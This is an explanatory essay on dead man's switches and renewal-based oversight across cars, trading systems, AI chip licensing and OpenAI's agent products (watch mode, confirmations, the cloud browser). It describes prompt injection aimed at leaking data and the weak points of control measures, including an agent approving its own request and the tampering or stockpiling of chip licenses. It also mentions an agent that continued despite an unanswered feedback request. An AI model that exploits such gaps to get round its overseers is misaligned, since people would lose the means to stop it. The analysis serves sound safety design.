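Suppose a driver traveling at 100 km/h looks down at a phone and never looks up. The table gives the latest moment each step may happen. A carmaker can act sooner or skip the milder steps.

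| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must do | Distance traveled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Ask the driver to look at the road, normally with a visual signal plus a sound or vibration | 139 meters |
| 8 seconds | Repeat the request more intensely, always with a sound or vibration | 222 meters |
| 13 seconds | Tell the driver to take over the steering immediately | 361 meters |
| 18 seconds | Begin bringing the car to a stop | 500 meters |

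The last limit is ten seconds after the first escalated request, which is why it falls at 18 seconds and not later.

The limits for hands are looser. The first request must come within five seconds of the driver letting go, or ten if the system can confirm that the driver is watching the road. A stronger request must follow within ten seconds, and the car must begin to stop within another ten, for a total of 25 or 30 seconds. Allowing less time for looking away is sensible, since a driver who is watching the road without holding the wheel can still notice a hazard.

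A driver can end an alert about hands just by touching the wheel. To end one about eyes, the driver must look back at the road for long enough to suit the situation, but the minimum is only 200 milliseconds. UNECE anticipated the weakness that investigators later found in Ford's system, and it requires manufacturers to deal with repeated short looks away. Manufacturers can choose how, for example by requiring a longer look at the road or giving the next alert at once.

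The regulation also lets drivers approve some individual actions. A car may propose a lane change and wait for the driver to confirm it. If the driver does not respond, the car stays in its lane. In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed new rules under which a car may overtake without explicit confirmation, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). The council considers this risky. The rules also allow hands-off driving on motorways. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) lists further draft changes from March, including to how a car detects disengagement.

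Under the older rule, the car changes lanes only if the driver approves. The newer rule lets it go ahead unless the driver intervenes, so the driver's control over that maneuver changes from something like a dead man's switch to a kill switch. The checks on hands and eyes therefore matter more, because they have to establish that a driver who does nothing is still watching.

### If the driver never responds

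Once the warnings run out, the car must come to a safe stop. If it can change lanes on its own or with the driver's confirmation, it must also be able to move toward a slower or emergency lane on a highway, where that is possible and safe. If a driver lets the warnings run out more than once, the system must become unavailable until someone restarts the car.

If the car then slows by four meters per second every second, it needs about seven more seconds and 96 meters to stop from 100 km/h. In the example above, it would stop about 25 seconds and 600 meters after the driver looked down.

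A stopped car may not be safe, because a car standing in a traffic lane has no equivalent of the signals that protect a stopped train. All three people who died in the two BlueCruise crashes were drivers of stationary vehicles. Stopping is still better if the driver has lost consciousness, since the car would otherwise continue at full speed with nobody supervising. But if the driver has merely looked at a text message, a loud noise is much safer than a stop. This is a good reason to give several warnings before stopping the car, even though they lengthen the time during which nobody is watching.

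### Why people stop watching

Psychologists studied this problem long before cars could steer themselves. During the Second World War, the British air force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines toward the end of a watch. Norman Mackworth built a test to find out, which he described in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). For two hours, a person watched a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps, one each second. Twelve times in each half hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and the person had to press a key.

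People missed about 16 percent of the jumps in the first half hour and 26 percent in the second. After that their performance declined only slightly, to 28 percent missed in the last half hour. Mackworth also found that telephoning people partway through and asking them to do better restored their performance for a time.

The clock test was tedious, but something happened every few minutes. A driver on a clear highway may go months without meeting a hazard the car fails to handle.

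In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate industrial tasks because they consider people unreliable, and then ask a person to monitor the automation, which people do badly. The person also loses skill through lack of practice, yet has to take over when conditions are unusually difficult. Bainbridge discussed the traditional remedy of making operators write down instrument readings at intervals, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A driver who nudges the wheel on request does something similar, as does a software developer who approves an agent's commands without reading them.

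Automation complacency is the tendency to check an automated system less because it usually works. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh measured it in a 1993 experiment with a simplified flight simulator. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system watched the engine gauges, and they had to catch any faults it missed. They caught 82 percent of these faults when the automation's reliability varied from one ten-minute block to the next, but only 33 percent when it stayed constant. Participants whose only task was to monitor the automation caught nearly all of them.

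In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention. They found it in both experts and beginners, and practice alone did not remove it. The drivers in the Autopilot crashes had a car that behaved consistently and, in many cases, a phone or a screen within reach, so the review suggests that they were not unusually careless.

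### Do the checks help?

IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* found that ordinary drivers showed signs of disengagement more than twice as often after a month with Volvo's Pilot Assist as they did at the start. By then, they were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

In the month-long Tesla study, the 14 drivers covered about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings, roughly one every three miles. They responded within about three seconds on average. Only 72 warnings escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout, 12 of them for the same driver.

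By the fourth week, warnings escalated 64 percent less often per 1,000 miles than in the first, but initial warnings had become 26 percent more frequent. Drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road and how to respond when a warning came. They also spent more of the time around each alert looking away, doing something else or with both hands off the wheel, and they took their hands off again sooner once an alert ended.

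Better reminders may not change this much. IIHS also reports on 29 people who each drove a Volvo for a month, some of them after an update to its attention reminders. The group with the updated reminders still did distracting activities for more than 30 percent of the time it used Pilot Assist. That group included more people who drove a lot on highways, so comparing the groups does not isolate the effect of the update.

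A test-track experiment reported in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor and colleagues, 2018) comes closer to separating gaze from attention. In it, 76 people supervised a highly reliable automated car that eventually failed to respond to an object in its path. Reminders kept people's eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of the 76 still crashed while looking at the object. The researchers attributed these crashes to drivers seeing the object but not understanding in time that they had to act. Neither a torque sensor nor a camera would have detected this problem.

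Carmakers still have reason to keep the checks, because even an imperfect one can wake someone who has dozed off, interrupt a long look at a phone or stop a car whose driver has collapsed. Alexandra Mueller, who led the Tesla study, called escalating reminders "very effective in getting drivers to change their behavior," but added that better safeguards must turn this into more attentive driving. Mackworth's telephone call also suggests that a well-timed interruption does some good, and 55 of the drivers in the test-track experiment did not crash in that way.

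The timing data from the Autopilot crashes give a rough idea of how much a camera could help. In 59 of the 109 crashes, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds, long enough for Regulation 171's first request to reach a driver who looked away just as the hazard appeared. In the other 50, that request could come too late unless the driver had already been looking away for a while or the carmaker had chosen a shorter limit. Prompt eye monitoring might therefore have prevented a substantial share of these crashes, but probably not most of them. This estimate comes from crashes before the recall, and good evidence on crash rates with and without monitoring would be much more informative.

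The case for the checks is therefore strongest for drivers who are asleep, ill or looking away for a long time. It is weaker for frequent short distractions, and weakest for a driver who is watching the road but trusts the car to respond to hazards. The checks also bring less benefit if they lead drivers or the carmaker's engineers to believe that the car can safely do more on its own. NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier for combining a weak check with a system that drivers could use almost anywhere.

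Another approach is to leave the driver some of the steering. Autopilot resisted manual steering and switched off its own steering when the driver pushed hard enough, which discouraged drivers from helping to steer. Some other systems let the driver make small corrections and then continue steering. According to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, people whose cars allow this were 40 to 48 percent less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. This finding relies on drivers' own reports rather than observed behavior, but the approach is promising for the same reason as the task-linked vigilance devices on trains, and it gives drivers no separate gesture to learn and repeat without thinking.

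## Timers that must be renewed in trading, software and AI chips

Trading software can send thousands of orders to a stock exchange in several seconds, so nobody can check each one first. Exchanges and brokers needed ways to stop such software long before companies began to use AI agents. One of these is a timer that the trader's software must keep renewing.

### How an order-cancelling timer works

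An order to buy or sell at a stated price can stay open on an exchange until someone accepts it or the trader cancels it. If the trader's computer loses its connection, the order stays open. Its price may soon be out of date, and other traders can take advantage of it before the trader reconnects.

Some exchanges let a trader set a countdown that cancels these orders unless a renewal arrives. Kraken, a cryptocurrency exchange, calls its version a dead man's switch. It recommends a timeout of 60 seconds and a renewal every 15 to 30 seconds. BitMEX's *Cancel All Of Your Order(s) After a Specified Timeout*, from another cryptocurrency exchange, gives an example with the same timeout and a renewal every 15 seconds. With BitMEX's settings, a lost connection might go like this:

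1. At 10:00:00, a renewal reaches the exchange, which sets the countdown to 60 seconds.
2. At 10:00:05, the connection fails.
3. The renewals due at 10:00:15, 10:00:30 and 10:00:45 do not arrive.
4. At 10:01:00, the countdown ends and the exchange cancels all the trader's open orders.

The countdown runs on the exchange's computers, so it continues even if the trader's computer has crashed.

In this example, the orders stay open for 55 seconds after the connection fails. A shorter timeout would reduce the delay but would also cancel orders during brief interruptions. If the software renews every 15 seconds, it can miss two renewals in a row and still reset the countdown with the third. If it renews every 30 seconds and misses one, the next is due just as the countdown ends. Kraken's *Dead man's switch*, the instructions for its futures market, recommends renewing every 15 to 20 seconds instead.

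A timer that must be renewed has to last longer than an ordinary outage but expire before serious harm can happen, and for some tasks no timeout can do both.

Traders also have to set the timer again after it expires. Kraken disables it until the next request to set it. *Set Auto-Cancel*, from the prediction market Polymarket, warns that an expired timer does not cover orders placed afterward. A program that reconnects and resumes trading may therefore be unprotected, whereas the bar on a lawn mower works the same way after every restart.

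The trading software normally sends the renewals as a heartbeat, so they would continue even if the trader were asleep. This handles a lost connection, but it does not help when connected software is doing the wrong thing.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about ten percent of all trading in listed US shares. On August 1, 2012, its software made billions of dollars' worth of trades that no customer had ordered, and the firm lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains what happened. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

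The fault was in SMARS, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. SMARS still contained code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg was supposed to count the shares traded and stop when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counting to a different point in the program. This left Power Peg unable to detect when an order had been filled, and Knight did not retest it.

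In late July 2012, Knight began installing new code so its customers could use a New York Stock Exchange program for retail investors. The new code reused a setting that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When customers' orders arrived on August 1, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending orders to the market.

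In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led Knight to make 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. The trades totaled more than 397 million shares.

Staff had a chance to catch the problem before the market opened. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled." Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

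Soon after the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit. The monitoring tool did not display the limit or send alerts, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

Knight left SMARS connected to the market while its technology team looked for the cause. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers then began to run Power Peg too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Like the guard on the Waterfall train, Knight's staff could have stopped the system, but nobody had prepared them to recognize when they should.

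### Why a heartbeat would not have helped

SMARS was running and connected throughout the failure. If it had sent a renewal every 15 seconds, about 180 in a row would have arrived on time. Even if a timer had expired, it would have cancelled only the open orders, and the trades already made would have stood.

Requiring a person to hold a switch might not have helped much either. Knight's staff were present and working on the problem, so they would probably have kept holding the switch while they looked for the cause. For the switch to be useful, Knight would have needed a rule that staff let go when they did not understand what the system was doing.

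A better heartbeat would have depended on the work itself. Another part of Knight's software detected that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this information to SMARS. If each renewal had required the trades to match the customers' orders, the renewals would probably have stopped very early. The task-linked vigilance devices on trains work on a similar principle.

### Limits that reject orders automatically

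US regulators already required brokers with direct access to exchanges to have a safeguard that did not depend on anyone noticing a problem. Under the market access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), these brokers' controls must be reasonably designed to reject an order before it reaches the exchange if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, has an inappropriate price or size, or appears to be a duplicate.

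Knight had been subject to most of this rule for about a year. It had limits on some positions, but they could not block orders. By the time SMARS stopped, Knight had net purchases of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and net sales of about $3.15 billion in another 74. If these positions grew at a steady rate, their combined size rose by

$6.65 billion / 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.5 million per second

At that rate, they would have passed the account's $2 million limit in about a second. A limit that low might also have blocked legitimate trades, but even a $100 million limit would have taken effect in about 40 seconds.

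Knight knew how to build such a control, because some strategies in one of its trading groups shut down automatically if they lost too much. It also had a recent warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after a system used test data in live trading. Knight fixed that system but did not consider more broadly whether its controls could stop erroneous orders.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

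A limit also has to cover the right orders. Knight had a price cap, but it did not apply to the 212 orders that set off the failure. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that oversees US brokers, warns firms against excluding certain order types from their price controls and criticizes unreasonable capital limits for trading desks.

The software around an AI agent could apply similar limits, for example by refusing to delete more than 100 records during a task. Like the speed limit on a robot arm, this would work even if the supervisor were slow to react. But the limit must apply to something closely related to harm, because a cap on the number of commands does little if one command can delete an entire database.

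### When stopping does harm

Stopping SMARS did not remove the unwanted positions that caused Knight's $460 million loss. An order-cancelling timer has the same limitation, because it withdraws offers to trade but does not undo completed trades.

The timer can make a trader's position riskier. Suppose a program buys 1,000 units of a cryptocurrency at $100 each. As a hedge, it also places an order to sell a matching futures contract, so that a gain on the contract will offset the loss on the currency if the price falls. The purchase goes through, but the connection fails before anyone accepts the second order, and the timer cancels it. If the price then falls by eight percent, the trader loses $8,000, most of which the hedge would have recovered.

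The exchange could also sell the currency automatically, but a large, sudden sale may get a poor price and push the market down further. One firm's trades can affect prices a lot. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume, and the price moved by more than ten percent.

A timer can also cancel orders when nothing is wrong. Kraken recommends turning the timer off before scheduled maintenance, because otherwise the exchange will cancel all the trader's orders when it comes back online. A trader who follows this advice must then remember to turn the timer on again.

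A half-finished task is an AI agent's equivalent of an unhedged position. Suppose an online shop asks an agent to move 10,000 customer records from an old database table to a new one. The agent copies each record and then deletes the original. If its permission expires after 6,000 records, the other 4,000 are still in the old table. The shop's website reads only one table, so it cannot find every customer. The shop would have been better off if the agent had finished or never started.

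Databases can prevent this with a transaction, which groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. If the agent stops before completing the transaction, the database discards the changes and leaves all 10,000 records in the old table. An ordinary transaction covers only one database, so it cannot undo emails or payments the agent has already sent. A long transaction may also lock records that other people need, so the agent should not leave one open while waiting for a person's approval.

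To give an agent a safe state, engineers therefore have to divide its task into parts that the system can either finish or undo, and make the stop take effect between them. The agent should ask for approval before starting a part that can't be undone, such as sending a payment. Smaller parts are better where possible, because a 30-second part can add 30 seconds to the stop delay.

Something other than the agent should handle the cleanup, because the agent may have caused the problem or lost the permissions it needs. This could be a separate program allowed only to undo unfinished work. UN Regulation 171 similarly requires a car to keep steering after its driver stops responding.

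### Credentials that expire

An agent needs a credential, such as a digital key, to use most online services. The service can make the credential expire after a few minutes to several hours. Once the credential expires, the service rejects the agent's next request, although it usually finishes any work it has already accepted.

In many systems, software renews the credential automatically. This helps protect against theft, because a stolen credential soon stops working. But renewal counts as continuous human sign-off only if a person approves it each time. Otherwise, an agent that is making a mistake can keep receiving new credentials, just as SMARS could have kept renewing a timer.

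When a person approves renewals, the credential's lifetime determines both the risk and the supervisor's workload. An agent that takes one action a second could take 3,600 actions after its supervisor approved an hour-long credential and left. A five-minute credential would reduce the number to 300, but the supervisor would have to approve 96 renewals in an eight-hour day. With ten agents, there would be 960 renewals, and the supervisor would probably start approving them without checking.

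Short lifetimes also make outages more disruptive. If the system that issues credentials fails for ten minutes, every agent with a five-minute credential loses access, perhaps halfway through a task, while most agents with hour-long credentials keep working. A company might reasonably use longer-lived credentials for reading files and very short-lived ones for deleting them.

### Approval requests that time out

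An approval timeout applies to one action instead of a period of time. In Temporal's example, a user tells an agent to delete all the test data from a production database, the live database a business relies on. The program cancels the deletion if nobody approves it within five minutes, the default wait.

Each request has an identifier, and the program checks that a decision matches the pending request. This prevents a late approval of one action from authorizing another. The countdown also survives a crash, so restarting the program does not give the request unlimited time.

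An outage does less harm here than with an expiring credential, because the risky action does not happen if the message never reaches the supervisor. But earlier actions may already have taken effect, so the program should request approval before the agent begins a group of changes that belong together.

Five minutes may be too short for someone in a meeting. Temporal lets developers extend the wait to hours or days, but the situation can change in that time. A table that held only test data in the morning might contain real customers' orders by the afternoon. Rechecking the action after approval, as Faramesh does, can catch some of these changes if the policy covers them.

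The approval arrives as a message from another program. In Temporal's example, a person sends it by running a short script. A developer tired of interruptions could automate that step, and an agent with access to the script might be able to approve its own request. The system therefore needs to verify who sent the approval. Temporal suggests that developers could also require several people to vote, which would make one careless or dishonest approval less dangerous.

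### Chips that run only with a current license

Some researchers want to apply a similar rule to the chips that train and run AI models. The chip would need a digital license from a regulator and would stop when the license ran out. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, described how this could work:

1. The regulator issues a small file for a particular chip. The file states how many clock cycles, the basic steps of a chip's operation, the chip may run. It also carries a digital signature that only the regulator can produce.
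2. The chip checks that the signature is genuine, the license is for that chip and it has not used the license before.
3. If the license is valid, the chip adds the allowance to a meter, which counts down as the chip works.
4. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another license. If it does not find one, it refuses to do any more computing.

Petrie's sample license allows 10^15 clock cycles. If a chip runs at 1.7 billion cycles per second, the license lasts

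10^15 / (1.7 × 10^9) ≈ 590,000 seconds

which is a little under seven days.

A dead man's switch suits AI chips better than a kill switch because a smuggler can hide a chip or keep it offline. A regulator cannot reliably send an "off" signal to such a chip, as *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) explains, but can withhold its next license.

A smuggler might also try to remove the mechanism. Petrie's version could be installed through an update to the chip's built-in software, but someone with the right equipment might be able to tamper with the hardware. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* instead proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block controls an essential part of the chip's work and stops that part unless the block has recently received authorization. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits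 they control.

In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) also consider slowing the chip down when a license expires, instead of stopping it completely. They cite Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licenses to unlock certain chip functions, as a commercial precedent. Petrie estimated in 2024 that the software version might be ready within a year, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still describes enforcement built into hardware as largely theoretical.

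Petrie expects companies to automate most of the reporting and license entry. If the regulator also approves renewals automatically, a license will show that an approved company has the chip, but not that anyone has checked what the chip is doing. That company could train a dangerous model until someone noticed and told the regulator to withhold licenses, so in practice the system would work like a slow kill switch.

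*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a more active role for the licensing authority, which would decide on renewals according to current risks, legal status and compliance with safety rules. Governments could then pause large AI projects by refusing to renew their licenses. This comes closer to continuous sign-off, although officials would approve a company's overall use of its chips, not an agent's individual actions.

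**Outages and the length of a license.** O'Gara and colleagues note that smaller allowances would require more frequent renewals, which would have both costs and benefits. Under Nitzberg's proposal to require confirmation every minute, a two-minute outage could stop every chip that depended on the same sender. A chip with several days left on its license would keep working, but harmful work could also continue on it for those days. A weekly license could therefore interrupt a long training run, but it would be far too slow to stop an agent from deleting files.

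Owners could make the delay even longer by saving up licenses. With ten unused licenses of seven days each, a chip could run for another ten weeks after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that regulators could demand proof that a chip has used its old licenses before issuing more. But a small reserve protects the owner from outages, so the regulator would have to decide how large a reserve to allow.

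Petrie's design may also run short of secure memory. The chip needs to record each license it has used, and it may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If each license used one bit, 100 bits would last less than two years with weekly renewals. Longer licenses would save memory, but the switch would take longer to act after renewals stopped.

Licenses concentrate power in whoever issues them, who could shut down a company's or a country's computers by not renewing them. Anyone who stole the signing key could also create valid licenses and defeat the system. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, or from a set fraction of them, such as two-thirds.

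If six out of nine regulators have to sign a license, a thief would need six keys to forge one, but four regulators could block one by refusing to sign or by going offline. Requiring all nine signatures would make forgery harder, but any one regulator could then stop every chip. If k out of n regulators must sign, then n − k + 1 of them can block a license. Spreading out the power helps, but the regulators still have to choose between making licenses hard to forge and making them hard to block.

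NVIDIA, the main designer of AI chips, opposes built-in controls of this kind. Its statement *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that they would create a single point of failure and be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors." It compares them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It also lists medical scanners and air-traffic radar among the systems that use NVIDIA's chips, and a sudden stop in either could be dangerous.

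NVIDIA has a commercial interest in avoiding such controls, and its statement is mainly about switches that work remotely without the owner's knowledge or consent. A license that the owner knows about is different, and regulators could limit the requirement to chips in large AI data centers. But the concern about a single point of failure still applies, because an attacker could stop all the chips by disrupting the license provider for long enough, without breaking into any of them.

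US lawmakers are considering a milder measure, the Chip Security Act, which aims to detect the smuggling of AI chips. It could involve inspections, company declarations or signals that verify a chip's location. The semiconductor industry's association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

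In mid-November, lawmakers were still negotiating the Chip Security Act as part of the annual defense bill, with the final text expected in December (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Rehman objects to the act's "periodic" inspections because owners who can predict an inspection can move the evidence beforehand. The East German railway lit its drivers' warning lights at random for a similar reason.

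The version Huizenga offered in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), does not direct officials to require a kill switch or anything else that may hinder a chip's functions. If a check fails to confirm that nobody has diverted a chip illegally, officials may require a report to the Commerce Department, but the chip can keep running.

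## OpenAI's watch mode and other designs that need a person present

In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an AI agent that used websites by looking at screenshots and moving a cursor. On some sites, it had a control called watch mode, which was much more like the bar on a lawn mower than a weekly chip license. Operator could keep working on those sites only while its user stayed to watch.

### How watch mode worked

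OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied the release, gives email as an example of a service where mistakes may do more harm, because the agent could share sensitive information by accident. A session in Gmail would go roughly like this:

1. The user asks Operator to sort some messages, and the agent opens Gmail.
2. Operator works for as long as the user stays active on the page.
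3. The user becomes inactive or goes to another page, and Operator pauses automatically.
4. A message tells the user to monitor mail.google.com if they want the work to resume. It warns that the site handles sensitive data and suggests enlarging the view of the agent's browser.
5. The user chooses "Monitor task" to continue or "Keep paused" to leave the agent stopped.

This is a dead man's switch, and the choice in the last step resembles the separate action that restarts a mower blade.

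In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator's browser with tools for research and running code. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), watch mode turned on when the agent used its visual browser in a sensitive context, such as a logged-in email or bank account, and stayed on for the rest of the task. Extending watch mode to the rest of the task is sensible because an agent that has read someone's email could still leak it after moving to another site.

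The rule applied only to the visual browser. ChatGPT agent could also read a user's files through connections to services such as Google Drive, and OpenAI does not describe watch mode for those connections. A user might therefore have had to supervise the agent when it opened a document as a web page, but not when it fetched the same document through a connection.

OpenAI listed watch mode as a safeguard against mistakes by the agent, attacks by outsiders and harmful requests from users. It seems weakest against harmful requests, since the person watching is the one who made the request. At most, it makes misuse more work, because the user can't leave the agent running unattended.

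### What OpenAI left unstated

Neither system card gives the timeout, which is how long a user can be inactive before the agent pauses. If an agent acts every five seconds, a 30-second timeout allows six more actions after the user walks away. A five-minute timeout allows 60, and the agent could send many emails in that time.

OpenAI also does not explain how it measured activity. A check based on mouse movement would detect presence much better than attention, as a car's steering sensor does. It may miss someone who is reading the screen closely, or count someone as active who is jiggling the mouse during a phone call.

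The cards also don't list the sensitive sites or explain what happened to an action already under way. Stopping partway through a booking may lose the seats, though an email can safely be left half-written for hours.

OpenAI also does not describe any equivalent of the speed limit on a robot arm. If an agent fills in and submits a form in two seconds, the user has little chance to spot a wrong address.

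Watch mode also appeared in Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, which OpenAI launched in October 2025. According to OpenAI's instructions, the agent would pause on certain sensitive sites, such as those of financial institutions, to ensure the user was watching. The programmer Simon Willison tried this soon after the launch and reported in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) that neither GitHub, where programmers store code, nor an online banking site seemed to trigger watch mode. The agent kept navigating even when he had switched to another application.

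This was one person's informal test, and the result has more than one possible explanation. The two sites may not have been on OpenAI's list, or the check may have looked only at which tab was active. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security, had described the rule as requiring an active tab, and a tab can stay active while another application covers it. The software could then count the user as present even if they couldn't see the page.

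### What the agent got wrong

OpenAI had good reason to want supervision. Before adding safeguards, it gave Operator's model 100 tasks resembling those it expected from users, such as shopping and managing email. OpenAI found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes, but the other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe:

- an email to the wrong recipient
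- two cases of removing email labels in bulk by mistake
- a reminder to take medication, set for the wrong date
- the wrong item in a food order

With only 100 tasks, the true rate of these more serious errors could plausibly be from about 2 to 11 percent. The errors also vary a lot in importance, from an annoyance like the wrong lunch to a missed dose of medication, which could be dangerous.

Outsiders can also cause errors through prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. In one set of tests, attackers tried to make ChatGPT agent find sensitive information and send it to them. OpenAI reports that the model resisted 67 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for a later version of Operator. These figures are for the model without its other safeguards,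 so they overstate the risk to users, but they explain why OpenAI did not want the agent working unsupervised in someone's mailbox.

### Confirmations and their results

OpenAI's main safeguard against mistakes was training Operator to ask the user for confirmation before finishing an action with effects outside the conversation, such as sending an email or buying something. OpenAI estimates that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90 percent. If that reduction applied to the five more serious errors, about one such error would remain in every 200 tasks.

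In a separate test of 607 tasks in 20 categories, the model asked for confirmation in an average of 92 percent of the cases that needed it. This measure is called recall. It counts how often the agent asks, not how often the user then catches a mistake. If both are necessary to prevent harm, then

share of mistakes prevented = r × c

where r is the recall and c is the share of mistakes that users notice when asked. With a recall of 92 percent, users would have to notice about 98 percent of mistakes to prevent 90 percent of them. If they noticed only half, confirmations would prevent

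0.92 × 0.5 = 46 percent

OpenAI does not explain how it calculated the 90 percent figure. The figure is so close to the recall that OpenAI may have counted nearly every request for confirmation as a mistake prevented. That would be optimistic, particularly for errors like the medication reminder, where the user has to notice one wrong date.

The later results for ChatGPT agent are similar overall and much better for the most important actions:

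| Type of action | How often ChatGPT agent asked when it should have |
|---|---|
| All relevant actions | 91.0% |
| Changing permissions, for example on shared documents | 100.0% |
| Sending high-stakes messages | 99.9% |
| Completing financial transactions | 100.0% |

OpenAI believes the overall figure is too low, because many of the apparent failures came from limitations of the test. OpenAI does not give the number of trials behind the other rows. The 99.9 percent score for high-stakes messages implies at least several hundred trials. A score of 100 percent is harder to interpret without the number of trials, since an agent that asked in 100 out of 100 trials could still fail to ask up to about 3 percent of the time.

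OpenAI also does not report how often either agent asked unnecessarily. An agent that asked before every click would have perfect recall, but its users would probably soon stop reading the questions.

All of these figures are about confirmations. OpenAI published no test of watch mode in either system card. The closest it comes is a remark about an attack that still worried its reviewers after they had improved the model. A separate automated monitor caught that attack, and OpenAI adds that watch mode also covers the example. This means a user would have had to be present, but not that the user would have noticed the attack.

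Researchers could easily test watch mode by asking people to supervise an agent in a practice mailbox, planting some errors and comparing how many people caught them with the feature on and off. The test-track experiment with automated cars did something similar, and many drivers crashed while looking straight at the obstacle. This gives us reason to doubt that people using watch mode would catch most errors, although an email user who notices a mistake can pause the agent without having to steer.

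Unlike confirmations, watch mode could pause an agent that had not identified a risk, because the pause depended on what the user was doing. Confirmations worked only if the model identified an action as risky and requested approval. A model that has misunderstood its task, or is following an attacker's instructions, may not do so.

### What replaced watch mode

None of the products that had watch mode still works. OpenAI moved Operator's functions into ChatGPT agent and closed the Operator website. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* now opens with a notice that the agent is no longer available, though the old description of watch mode remains further down. The Atlas browser stopped working on August 9, 2026, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year* (2026).

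For browser tasks, OpenAI now directs people to the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work, its service for longer tasks. This browser runs on a remote computer and, unlike watch mode, doesn't need the user to keep watching. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, a task can continue after users close their computer or turn off their phone. The agent pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation.

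The cloud browser can do this inside private accounts. It gained the ability to sign in to websites on August 25, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*, and the user stays signed in for later tasks until the session expires. OpenAI's examples include updating records in accounting software. Logged-in accounts were the kind of place where ChatGPT agent had required someone to watch.

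OpenAI's instructions for the cloud browser do not mention watch mode. The company may still check for a user's presence on a few sites without documenting it, but a general requirement that users be present would contradict what it tells them. Watch mode therefore seems to be gone, at least as a rule for work in sensitive accounts.

Several other checks have taken its place. By default, the cloud browser asks before it opens a new website. Users can instead let ChatGPT judge which addresses are safe, or allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. According to OpenAI, the browser built into ChatGPT's desktop app also asks about new websites, unless the user has already allowed the site or chosen a looser setting. Even on an allowed site, the agent should still ask before an action that is hard to reverse or that commits the user to something, such as a payment.

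OpenAI's newest agents, called dots, keep working after the user leaves but ask for approval before sensitive actions (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). On December 2, OpenAI extended them to subscribers of its cheaper Plus plan. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television the user bought weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the store's policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Watch mode would make dots almost useless, because they are meant to notice things while the user is busy elsewhere.

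OpenAI has not given a reason for the change, though it warned in 2025 that it might revisit watch mode as other safeguards improved. A likely explanation is that watch mode took too much of the user's time. Supervising a 20-minute task under watch mode takes 20 minutes, while approving one payment at the end takes perhaps ten seconds. Someone who has to stay on one agent's page also cannot easily supervise ten agents at once. Requiring users to stay on the page protected them, but it also removed much of the reason to have an agent.

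If confirmations are the only safeguard, the user's absence stops only the steps that the agent considers risky. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in a public catalogue of agents, notes that ChatGPT agent could sometimes continue even when a user did not answer its request for feedback.

The change is reasonable for searching and comparing prices, where mistakes do little harm, but harder to justify for managing a mailbox. Two of the five more serious errors in OpenAI's early test involved removing email labels in bulk, which a model might easily classify as routine tidying.

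### Holding down a key before a deletion

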